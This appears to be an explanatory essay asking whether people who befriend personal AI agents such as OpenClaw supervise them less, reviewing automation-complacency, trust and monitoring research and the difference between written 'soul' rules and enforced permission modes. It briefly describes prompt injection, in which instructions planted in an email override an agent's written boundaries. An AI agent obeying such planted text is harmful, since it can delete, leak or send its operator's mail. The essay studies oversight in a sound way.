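# Do people who treat their AI agents as companions supervise them less? What research on automation complacency predicts

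## What the operator of a personal AI agent supervises

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks for one person, with access to that person's email, files, calendar or browser. The operator sets the agent up, grants its permissions and answers for what it does. Some operators also give the agent a name and a personality, chat with it and come to regard it as company. It matters whether these operators watch their agents less closely than other people do, because an agent that can act on a mailbox can delete, leak or send email against the operator's wishes.

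Engineers and psychologists have studied a related question for decades in cockpits, control rooms and cars. They use the term automation complacency when a person monitors an automated system less than its failures warrant and so misses some of them. Most of this research concerns autopilots and alarms, which people rarely treat as companions. Applying its findings to a named agent on someone's phone requires several inferences, any of which could be wrong, and they are easier to judge using one real agent as an example.

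### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the open-source agent OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. He first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it twice in January 2026 after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms, that by March 2026 OpenClaw had more stars (roughly, bookmarks) than any other software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and over 360,000 by late April. Stars measure interest but are a poor measure of how many people run the agent every day.

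OpenClaw contains no AI model of its own. It runs on the operator's machine, often a small computer that stays on around the clock, and connects that machine to a model such as Claude. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study, examines how an installation works. The central process, which the paper calls the gateway, receives a message from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram and passes it to the model with the stored context. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done. OpenClaw stores what the agent needs to remember between conversations in plain text files and a small database on the same machine's disk.

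The agent also acts when nobody has written to it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates a scheduled job named "Proactive check", which normally starts the agent every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day. A run that finds nothing worth reporting ends without a message, so the agent can check the inbox a dozen times without notifying the operator. Li and colleagues place OpenClaw as high as level 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where a level 4 agent breaks a complex goal into parts and completes them by itself, and a level 5 agent has no human oversight.

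### A character in a text file

A new OpenClaw installation comes with a partly written character. The first-run file, OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, is headed "Birth Sequence" and begins "You just woke up." IDENTITY.md has blanks for a name, a "creature", a "vibe", an emoji and an avatar. SOUL.md holds tone, opinions and boundaries, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The software inserts these texts into the model's input in each normal session, and the model then writes in that character. Operators can develop the character further with a ready-made instruction in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which adds, among other things, the line "Be the assistant you'd actually want to talk to at 2am."

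A personified agent is one presented with a name, role or character, whatever its user believes about it. Personification is close to the default, so a name alone doesn't prove that someone treats an agent as a companion. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw* (2026), Deni Ellis Béchard describes naming an agent "Cy" and choosing "sharp and efficient" for its manner, despite having no pressing need for an agent. A friend of Béchard's texted from a home sauna with an agent called "Samantha" and planned to give it a preloaded credit card with a $100 limit. Neither anecdote establishes what the owner felt, but the planned limit suggests that a person can chat casually with a named agent and still restrict its spending.

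### Written rules and enforced permissions

SOUL.md has a section for boundaries, which an operator can easily mistake for enforced rules. The unofficial tutorial *Day 1* supplies a starter character, Nova, whose file includes the sentence "I ask before deleting, overwriting or sending anything on the user's behalf". The tutorial then warns that such a line is "an instruction the model usually follows, not an enforced rule".

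A written rule is text in the model's input. The model usually follows it, but other text in the input can override it, including the operator's latest request or instructions a stranger has put in an email to hijack the agent (prompt injection). OpenClaw's security documentation calls such rules "soft guidance only". An enforced permission is program code that checks each command the model requests against a stored policy before the machine runs it. The code can refuse the command whatever reasons the model gives. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five such policies for commands on the operator's machine.

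| Mode | What the software does with a command | What the operator is asked |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Blocks it | Nothing |
| allowlist | Runs it if it is on an approved list, otherwise refuses | Nothing |
| ask | Runs it if it is on the list, otherwise waits | To approve each unlisted command |
| auto | Runs it if it is on the list, otherwise sends eligible commands to an automatic reviewer | To decide the cases the reviewer passes on |
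| full | Runs it | Ordinarily nothing |

The default setting is "full". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the product assumes one trusted operator on their own machine. That is a defensible choice for a hobby tool, since constant prompts would drive people away. But if an operator only writes "ask me first" into SOUL.md, the software does not enforce that request.

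Enforced permissions also have gaps. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that tool policy filters tools by name, not effect, so an operator who denies the file-writing tool but allows shell commands has not made the agent read-only. Still, the agent has much less freedom to change these permissions than to change SOUL.md. The SOUL.md template invites the agent to revise the file as it goes, provided it tells the user. According to the security documentation, the built-in tool that lets an agent change OpenClaw's settings blocks changes to those that govern command approval.

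### Five jobs in one week

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked on remotely operated vehicles, gave the standard account of what people do once a machine takes over a task. He called this supervisory control, in which a person instructs an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) divides it into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. These roles also fit the operator of an email agent well.

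Suppose an operator gives Nova access to a mailbox. Planning means deciding what the agent is for, which account to connect and which permission mode to set. The operator might let Nova file newsletters and draft replies, but not delete anything from a client. Teaching turns the plan into instructions. Sheridan's operators did this by programming a computer, while Nova's operator types a paragraph of English into AGENTS.md, the file for working rules. Writing English is much easier than programming, but it is also vaguer. For example, it may be unclear whether an automatic receipt from a client's billing system counts as mail from a client.

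From Monday the operator monitors the agent, mostly by glancing at chat messages on a phone. In those messages the agent describes its own work, in the voice the operator chose for it. The session transcripts, stored on a disk at home, record what the agent did. On Thursday a client asks about an invoice, and the operator finds it in the archive with six others. The operator intervenes by stopping the agent, moving the invoices back and answering the client by hand. On Saturday the operator learns from the mistake by reading through the week's transcripts, working out that Nova had filed anything with a PDF attachment as a receipt, and rewriting the rule.

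What the operator learns feeds into the next round of planning. The security documentation advises operators to start with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence". Béchard likewise recommends treating the agent like a new hire, under close supervision while trust is being established. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open where the confidence comes from. Forty correctly filed invoices are a good basis for it, but an operator whose confidence comes from forty pleasant conversations will widen the permissions without having learned anything about the filing. Companionship could therefore do damage when the operator decides what Nova may access, as well as when they neglect to check its work.

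### Before, during and after

An operator can catch a bad action by reviewing it before approval, watching it as it happens, or auditing it afterwards.

The operator approves actions through approval prompts, in which the agent asks for permission before it acts. The operator has to answer the prompt but can do so without reading it. OpenClaw's *Approvals* lists three possible answers: allow once, allow always, or deny. For a scheduled job, "allow always" creates a standing grant for the exact command, which by default lasts until the operator revokes it or changes the job. A single answer can therefore authorize hundreds of later runs without another prompt.

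An operator can watch the agent without being prompted, but nothing prompts them to, so they have to choose to look at the right moment. They will not do that for a check at four in the morning.

An operator can audit the agent's work at a convenient time. Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcripts record the conversation, the tools the agent used and traces of the model's reasoning, with separate logs for scheduled jobs. They also warn that the same input may not produce the same behaviour twice, so an operator cannot reliably find out what happened by rerunning a task. Although an operator who finds a misfiled invoice can move it back to the inbox, an audit often comes too late to undo a mistake, such as sending the wrong email.

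Oversight quality, then, is the probability that the operator notices a harmful action and stops it in time. If approval, watching and auditing each had an independent chance of doing so, *a*, *w* and *r*, the total would be

Q = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − w)(1 − r).

With made-up values of one third for each, Q is about 70%, and halving all three lowers it to 42%. With approval prompts off, as they are by default, Q starts at 56% and the same halving lowers it to 31%. These figures assume the three checks are independent, which is generous because the same person does all three, and someone too trusting to read a prompt is probably too trusting to open a log. A change in the operator's attitude could therefore matter more than a fault in any one safeguard.

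### The argument and its rivals

The worry about companion agents comes down to four premises:

1. Some operators treat their agents as companions.
2. Rapport, the sense of a friendly relationship that builds up over repeated interaction, raises trust.
3. Trust lowers monitoring.
4. Less monitoring lets failures through.

If all four hold, some operators of companion agents supervise them less well than they would if they had the same agent with the same permissions but had not befriended it. Simply comparing enthusiasts who befriend their agents with casual users would not isolate the effect of friendship, because the enthusiasts may also know far more about computers or give their agents far more to do.

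The premise that some operators have companions is true if even a few do, but how many do determines how much the argument matters. The other three premises are causal claims, which are harder to establish. Trust here means the operator's belief that the system will do what is wanted when the outcome is uncertain. Liking a system may not produce that belief, just as people can be fond of a friend without trusting that friend to do their taxes. Less monitoring may not be a mistake either, since an operator whose agent has filed ten thousand emails correctly ought to check less than one who installed it yesterday. The argument holds only if trust rises without a matching rise in reliability and the lost monitoring was useful. An operator who used to skim chat messages and catch nothing loses nothing by stopping.

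Chains like this one also weaken with length. In the simplest statistical model, the effect of rapport on missed failures is the product of the effects at each link. If one standard deviation more rapport raised trust by half a standard deviation, and each of the two later links halved the change again, missed failures would change by an eighth of a standard deviation. Even if three separate literatures each found a sizable effect for one link, the combined effect could be too small for an operator to notice.

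Personification may also weaken oversight without raising trust. An operator could think Nova is quite unreliable and still feel rude reading its logs, as they might feel going through a colleague's desk. They could also mistake the boundary in SOUL.md for a safety control, because a character that says it always asks first sounds like one that does. An experiment that measured only trust would miss both effects.

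Attachment may also increase attention. People who enjoy an agent's company read its messages and may notice sooner than an indifferent user when it starts behaving oddly. Someone who has spent time editing SOUL.md also knows where the files are. How much this helps depends on whether the operator checks the agent's actions as well as the conversation, which is the enjoyable part. An operator can read every message without opening the transcript that shows which emails the agent deleted.

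## Automation complacency and how it is measured

An operator who reads every chat message from an agent but never opens its transcripts may be complacent, or may have better uses for their time. Telling the two apart requires a way to measure complacency. Psychologists took some time to find one because they borrowed the term from accident investigators, who used it loosely.

### From accident reports to the laboratory

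In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were preoccupied with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, while the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet over the Florida Everglades. Someone probably nudged the control column, which switched off the altitude hold, and nobody noticed the slow descent until seconds before the crash. About a hundred people died. Accidents like this suggested that pilots could stop watching an instrument because they were relying on automation.

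NASA began collecting confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers in 1976, and its analysts used complacency as a category. They defined it roughly as self-satisfaction that leads to a lapse of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) repeats this definition. Earl Wiener, an American researcher who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term was useful for air safety. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes this line from Wiener's paper: "Complacency is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", meaning experience, training and knowledge. If these do cause complacency, an investigator can find a cause of it in any competent crew.

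The term "complacency" is still used loosely. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and, as Aerossurance reports, classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. The workers were walking along railway lines and had no automation to monitor. A label that fits three quarters of the incidents doesn't explain much about any one of them, and investigators usually apply it when they already know something went wrong.

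### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured complacency by how many of an automated system's failures a person caught, rather than as a state of mind. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), who later used the same simulation, describe it in detail in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

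Participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle and switched eight pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons. At the same time, they monitored four engine gauges. Occasionally a gauge showed an abnormal value, and an automated system normally reset it. When the automation failed, the participant had ten seconds to correct the gauge by hand. Otherwise the gauge reset itself and the computer recorded a miss without telling the participant.

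Reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation fixed. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Bagheri and Jamieson's version had 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, so the automation left two for the person to catch at the high setting (87.5%) and seven at the low setting (56.25%).

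After about 20 minutes, the groups differed in how many automation failures they caught. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33%, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82%. The variable automation's average reliability fell between the high and low settings, so average reliability can't explain the gap. The changes in reliability seem to have kept people monitoring the automation.

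Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the gauge task alone, without the joystick or pumps. People neglected this sort of automation while flying, but when they had only the gauges to watch, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the three-task experiment with 24 people and got one different result. Detection was poorest in the group whose automation had constant high reliability, while the group with constant low reliability did better. That would make sense if people stop checking the automation only when its record is both good and steady. A personal agent that files newsletters correctly every day for a month has that kind of record.

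The experiment was very different from supervising an email agent. Participants had ten seconds to react, whereas someone whose agent misfiles an invoice has days. They also faced failures every few minutes, which nobody would tolerate from an email agent. The study shows that people can begin to monitor a reliable system less closely within a single session, but its detection rates can't be applied to agents.

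### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and explained complacency in terms of attention. A person doing several jobs has to divide attention among them. Manual jobs get worse as soon as they are neglected. For example, the aircraft leaves the rectangle if the person lets go of the joystick. The automated job usually runs correctly without attention, so people shift their attention to the manual jobs, even if they aren't lazy or self-satisfied.

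The process can also reinforce itself. When a person skips checking the gauges and sees no consequence, either because nothing failed or because nobody reported the failure, skipping seems harmless and the next check becomes easier to skip. Participants in the gauge experiment never learned that they had missed failures. Similarly, an operator whose agent has archived a client's invoice may not know until the client asks about it.

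On this account, even people who regard their personal agent as a mere tool will neglect to supervise it, because they got it so that they could do something else, and monitoring is therefore never their only task. Any effect of companionship would add to that neglect. A study that found companion users checking very little would not show that companionship reduces supervision unless it also found that other users check more.

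### Errors that look like complacency

Automation bias is following an automated system's advice or output instead of one's own check. It produces errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person does nothing because no alarm sounded. Suppose Nova, the email agent from the earlier example, drafts a reminder to a client about an unpaid invoice. The operator sees the client's payment on the bank statement but sends the reminder anyway. This is automation bias without complacency, because the operator looked carefully enough but gave the draft more weight than the evidence.

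Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that people who follow wrong advice may fail to gather all the information that would expose it, gather the information but discount it, or look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Incomplete checking is more or less the same as complacency, which is why research on complacency overlaps so much with research on following wrong advice.

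People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a shift. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The volunteers had no automation to rely on and no other task.

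Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that attention declines over a long watch because people can't sustain the effort it takes, not because they are bored. They note that people on watch report heavy workload, fatigue and headaches. If a first-time operator who is thoroughly suspicious of Nova watches it work for an hour and reads the last forty actions less well than the first forty, that is a vigilance decrement. "Complacency" describes it poorly, because the operator is trying hard to pay attention.

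People also miss rare targets when they search pictures or lists. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner on each image. An operator might check 500 deleted emails for any from clients, find none in the first 300 and skim the rest. This can happen to a fresh, attentive person within five minutes, and it would also happen if a human assistant had produced the list.

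An operator shows complacency alone if they leave an archive in the care of their AI agent, Nova, get busy with a tax return and don't open the archive for three weeks, even though Nova misfiled something in each of the three weeks before. The operator had good reason to check and didn't. They weren't following advice, keeping a long watch or searching through hundreds of items.

Only complacency and automation bias depend on what the person believes about the system, so friendship with an agent is most likely to affect those two. Tiredness and the rarity of failures affect operators equally whether or not they like the agent. A fair comparison of operators who like the agent with those who don't would need equally long monitoring periods and equally rare failures.

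### Missing a failure may be the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized the laboratory measure of complacency. A person monitoring several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their glances optimally will miss some failures that begin and end while they are looking elsewhere. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, which Moray and Inagaki define as looking less often than an optimal observer would. To show that someone was complacent, an experimenter first needs to calculate how often an optimal observer would look at each display.

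They also thought the word "complacency" was unfair. Aerossurance quotes their remark that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Moray later proposed calling too little monitoring "complacent", too much "sceptical", and about the right amount "eutectic", though the last term never caught on.

The mailbox example illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Nova misfiles one client email every ten days on average. Checking the archive takes the operator five minutes and reveals every mistake since the last check. Each day a misfiled email goes undiscovered adds 25 minutes of apologies and chasing later. How often should the operator check?

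If the operator looks every *T* days, the looking costs 5/*T* minutes a day. A mistake lies undiscovered for *T*/2 days on average, and there are 0.1 mistakes a day, so delay costs 0.1 × 25 × *T*/2 = 1.25*T* minutes a day. In general, with *c* for the cost of a look, *λ* for the rate of mistakes and *h* for the cost of each day's delay, the total is lowest at

*T* = √(2*c* / *λh*).

With these numbers, the best interval is two days. If Nova improves to one mistake every 40 days, the best interval becomes four days.

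| Operator looks | Total cost per day, one mistake in 10 days | Total cost per day, one mistake in 40 days | Mistakes found within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 100% |
| Every 2 days | 5.0 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 50% |
| Every 4 days | 6.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 25% |
| Every 7 days | 9.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 14% |

Suppose an experimenter counts any mistake not found within a day as a miss, much as the flight simulation did after ten seconds. The ideal operator of the worse agent would miss half the mistakes, while the ideal operator of the better agent would miss three quarters. Someone who saw only the detection rates would conclude that the better agent's reliability had made its operator complacent, even though both operators did exactly what they should.

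Looking weekly is careless with the worse agent, where it nearly doubles the cost, but close to fine with the better one, where it adds only about 16%. Because of the square root, an operator who wants to look half as often and still feel sensible has to believe that the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, or feel that each look costs four times as much. Rapport could change either belief, and a look might feel more costly if opening the log felt like prying. A modest change in either would alter the interval only a little.

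The calculation is different for actions that nobody can undo. If Nova wants to send an email, reading the draft only helps if the operator does it before the email goes out. Suppose reading a draft takes one minute and sending a bad email wastes five hours. If one draft in 200 is bad, reading saves an average of a minute and a half per draft, so the operator should read them all. If one in 400 is bad, reading saves an average of only 45 seconds per draft, which is less than the minute it takes. The operator then does better on average by reading none of them, even though every bad email gets sent.

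All of this assumes that the operator knows how often the agent goes wrong. In practice, operators have to estimate it, mostly from what they found in earlier checks. Someone who stops checking will keep using the old estimate even after a new model or plug-in has changed the agent. I would therefore not use the optimal observer to excuse an operator who hasn't checked the agent recently.

### What people's eyes were doing

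The obvious way to answer Moray and Inagaki is to measure where people look. Bagheri and Jamieson recorded their participants' gaze 30 times a second. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable looked at the gauges significantly less than those whose automation had constant low reliability or variable reliability. Their poor detection was therefore accompanied by a real difference in attention.

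To find out whether participants looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson built the missing benchmark. They gave each of the three tasks a penalty that ran from 1 for someone who never looked at it to 0 for someone who looked at nothing else. They estimated the values in between by having people glance at one task at fixed intervals set by a metronome. Then they added up the three penalties and worked out how to divide one glance per second among the tasks to get the lowest total. The best schedule was to look at the aircraft every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same for high and low reliability.

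By that standard, the people with constant high reliability did monitor the gauges too little, while the groups with variable reliability came close to the optimum. But the benchmark is debatable because Bagheri and Jamieson scored the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven. This scoring follows from telling participants that the three tasks were equally important. If each missed failure had carried a fixed penalty, as in the mailbox example, people with the more reliable automation would have had good reason to look at the gauges less.

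Bagheri and Jamieson themselves doubted that complacency was the explanation. Participants in every group divided their glances more efficiently over the two hours, whereas complacency should get worse the longer the automation performs well. The doubt is reasonable, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the participants were learning an unfamiliar game, so their improving skill could easily have hidden a growing neglect of the gauges.

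A larger experiment suggests that people don't always look less at a more reliable system, even when an optimal observer might. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They spread their gaze about equally, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. Heavier workload did make detection worse, as the attentional account predicts. Participants also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is a problem for operators of agents, since an agent that has overlooked something gives them nothing to react to.

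### A simpler benchmark

Researchers can avoid the argument over optimal glances by studying a task where they know what a proper check includes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Each diagnosis had a known set of readings that would confirm or refute it. Participants had to click to see each reading, so the experimenters could score exactly how much of the check a person had done.

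On average, participants looked at 60% of the relevant readings. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair. On the earlier faults, these participants had looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. This is about the most direct laboratory evidence linking less checking to missed failures, though it comes from 23 engineering students.

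The same experiment also partly supports Moray and Inagaki. When the aid failed to raise an alarm, the people who noticed the fault had not looked significantly more than the people who missed it. With so few participants, a real difference could have gone undetected, but nobody could have told from that miss alone who was complacent. And a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed, so a measure that only counted looks would have rated their checking as complete.

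### Personality and expertise

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire on attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines and video recorders. MITRE describes it as a measure of the potential for complacency, so a high score doesn't show that someone has failed to monitor an automated system.

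Several of the scale's items measure trust, which makes it awkward to use for testing whether trust causes complacency. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) developed a new scale and treated the tendency toward complacency as similar to trust but distinct from it. If they are right, some operators will do little checking whatever they think of their agent. These people might also be more eager to get an agent or befriend one, so researchers using a survey could mistake the effect of temperament for an effect of companionship.

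Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. In a 2001 simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, summarized by Manzey and colleagues, pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. An automated aid helped them when its advice was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit. Knowing an agent's software well may similarly help a hobbyist understand its transcripts, but only if the hobbyist reads them.

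### Practising on failures

Telling people that automation can fail does little to reduce their complacency. Bahner and colleagues warned all participants that the aid might be wrong and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly, and half with one that failed to announce two of ten faults. The experimenters made sure the second group noticed these failures.

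In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the people who had received only the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The trained group had also requested more information while everything seemed normal, about 19 readings a minute against the warned group's 14. Experiencing one real failure brought the warned group almost level with the trained group. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, compared with 18% of the trained group.

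Practice with missing alarms did not make people check the diagnoses more, however, and both groups followed the wrong one about equally often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. In a further study by the same three, exposure to failures again reduced complacency, and 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That rate is far below the 74%, even though both come from much the same simulated spacecraft, which is a good reason not to expect either figure from people with email agents.

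Parasuraman and Manzey state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate completely. They also suggest that experiencing failures reduces the bias much more than a warning does, and a few failures may be enough. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures changed people's behaviour more than trouble-free experience did.

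Taking the work back at intervals also counters complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer simulation of human monitoring, reproduces this established finding. Nova's operator might sort the mail by hand one day a month. The operator could also plant a test invoice to see whether Nova files it correctly and, if it doesn't, whether anyone notices. Going by the spacecraft results, a drill with invoices would make the operator more careful about invoices but not about the calendar.

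## Trust, reliance and monitoring in process control

In the spacecraft experiments, people checked an automated aid more after seeing it fail. One explanation is that the failure lowered their trust, and that people check systems less when they trust them. This link between trust and checking is the third premise of the argument about companion agents. To test it, researchers have to measure what people believe about a system separately from what they do with it.

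Most later research starts from Lee and See's 2004 review. *Trust in Automation* treats trust as an attitude, and one that requires the person to have something to lose. Reliance is leaving the task to the system or accepting its output. Monitoring is how often the person looks at what the system is doing. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can record reliance and monitoring directly.

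An operator may trust Nova without relying on it, for example by writing a letter of condolence by hand despite being confident that Nova would write a good one. Another operator, in hospital for a week, may rely on Nova without trusting it, letting it answer routine mail because nobody else will, even though they expect one reply in ten to be wrong. The second operator might read every reply or none of them, so we can't infer how closely people watch an agent from the fact that they rely on it.

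Researchers often blur these distinctions. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists several studies that used reliance as a measure of trust. Such studies can't test whether trust changes behaviour, because they assume that it does.

### Two pumps and a heater

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. The volunteers could switch each of the plant's two pumps and its heater between automatic and manual control. They rated their trust as they went along, and on some runs a pump developed a fault.

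Trust fell after a fault and came back over several runs. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarizes. Trust on each run depends on trust on the run before, how much milk the plant produced, and whether a pump was faulty. In simplified form,

Trust(*t*) = *a* × Trust(*t* − 1) + *b* × Output(*t*) − *c* × Fault(*t*).

The first term makes trust recover slowly after a fault. As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 0.6, someone's trust has settled at 8 out of 10, and a single fault lowers it by 3 points. Each later run without a fault leaves 60% of the remaining shortfall, so trust goes from 5 to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4. In *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, Raeth and Reising (1998) adapted the model for fighter pilots and explained that Lee and Moray looked back only one run because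 adding earlier runs didn't improve the fit.

The evidence is mixed on whether trust fully recovers after a fault. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reports that Lee and Moray's volunteers regained some trust even while a fault continued, but did not return to their earlier level. In Jieun Lee's own experiments with a rebuilt version of the plant, error-free running could restore trust. A fault can lower trust only if someone notices it.

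The volunteers' choice between automatic and manual control also depended on their self-confidence. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on the plant. In the second, the combination of trust in the automation and self-confidence in manual control matched what people did. As a rule of thumb, people use the automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

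By this rule, an operator who rates Nova 7 out of 10 at filing invoices and themselves 9 will file the invoices by hand. If they rate Nova 4 at configuring a home server and themselves 2, they will leave the server to Nova. They therefore rely on the agent for the job where they trust it less and are less able to recognize a mistake. This seems a realistic worry for hobbyists, who often want an agent for the jobs they can't do.

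John Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are very high for psychology, but trust alone doesn't explain them, because the model also included self-confidence and each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control. A third experiment, with different faults, replicated the result and found that these preferences matched people's general attitudes to automation. In a warehouse simulation and a task of spotting hostile ships, Patton later found that people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

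The order in which people learn a job may also matter. Patton cites an experiment from 2000 in which Moray and colleagues found that people who first did the task by hand had more confidence in their own performance than people who started with the automation. Operators who give Nova the bookkeeping before doing it themselves may be slow to take it back.

The self-confidence rule is about who does the job, not how closely the person watches. In his fourth experiment, John Lee examined the information people used to run the plant and found that they monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray (1996) reached the same conclusion in *Trust in automation Part II*, from two experiments with a similar plant. Trust in the automation had a high positive correlation with its use and an inverse relationship with monitoring.

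Patton gives the correlation between trust and monitoring in Muir and Moray as −0.41 and lists six participants for each of the study's correlations. If each person counted as a single data point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.92 to 0.60, which includes strong correlations in either direction. The participants gave ratings after every session, so the study contains more information than this calculation uses. Even so, six people is a small sample for a result that researchers have cited for thirty years.

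A more awkward problem with both sets of experiments is that the plant's faults changed people's trust but also gave them a good reason to watch. Someone who sees a pump malfunction will watch it closely even without a feeling of distrust. To apply the result to friendship with an agent, researchers would need to raise trust without changing the agent's reliability.

### Which kind of trust a personality could raise

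Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the job. Purpose is why the system exists and whether its designers' intentions match what the user wants. An operator might trust Nova because it filed last month's invoices correctly (performance), because it looks up each sender in the client list before filing (process), or because its makers built it to serve its owner rather than an advertiser (purpose).

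These categories come from research on human relationships. Bonnie Muir took three stages of trust between people (predictability, dependability and faith) and applied them to machines. Jieun Lee matches them to performance, process and purpose respectively. Faith differs from the other two because it covers situations that the track record doesn't. The psychologists who proposed it for human relationships wrote that it lets people "go beyond the available evidence".

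A likeable personality most directly affects judgments of an agent's purpose. An agent that remembers a birthday and asks how the interview went seems to mean well. Its manner is not evidence of how accurately it files invoices, so an operator who thought about it would not change their estimate of Nova's performance. But people don't always think about it, and Lee and See argue that trust grows out of feelings as well as reasoning, so liking Nova could raise an operator's opinion of its filing too. Experiments on anthropomorphism can test how far human-like design has this effect.

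These bases of trust may affect monitoring differently. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people supervised an automated monitoring task. People with higher performance-based trust looked at the task less. Process-based and purpose-based trust showed no such correlation.

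If that result holds for agents, operators could grow fond of Nova and believe in its good intentions without checking its filing any less. Rapport would reduce monitoring only if it also persuaded them that Nova was good at the job. The result is the best evidence in the process-control tradition against the worry that people supervise companions less, but it comes from only three experiments, and a small sample can miss a real correlation. The experiments also measured glances at a display within a laboratory session, so they can't show how months of daily conversation would affect monitoring.

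Purpose-based trust could matter more when the operator decides what to permit. When the operator first considers giving Nova a bank login, Nova has no record of paying bills. With little past performance to go on, the operator has to rely on a general sense of what Nova is like, which its personality shapes. This is an inference from the definition of faith, and the monitoring experiments didn't test it.

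Muir expected people to base their trust in a machine first on its predictability and last on faith. She and Moray found the reverse, with faith the best early predictor of overall trust. But *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and did not find faith to be the best predictor. Jieun Lee's thesis found that dependability predicted trust best from the first encounter onwards. These later results weaken the concern that people will trust a charming new agent on faith.

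### How strong the correlation is

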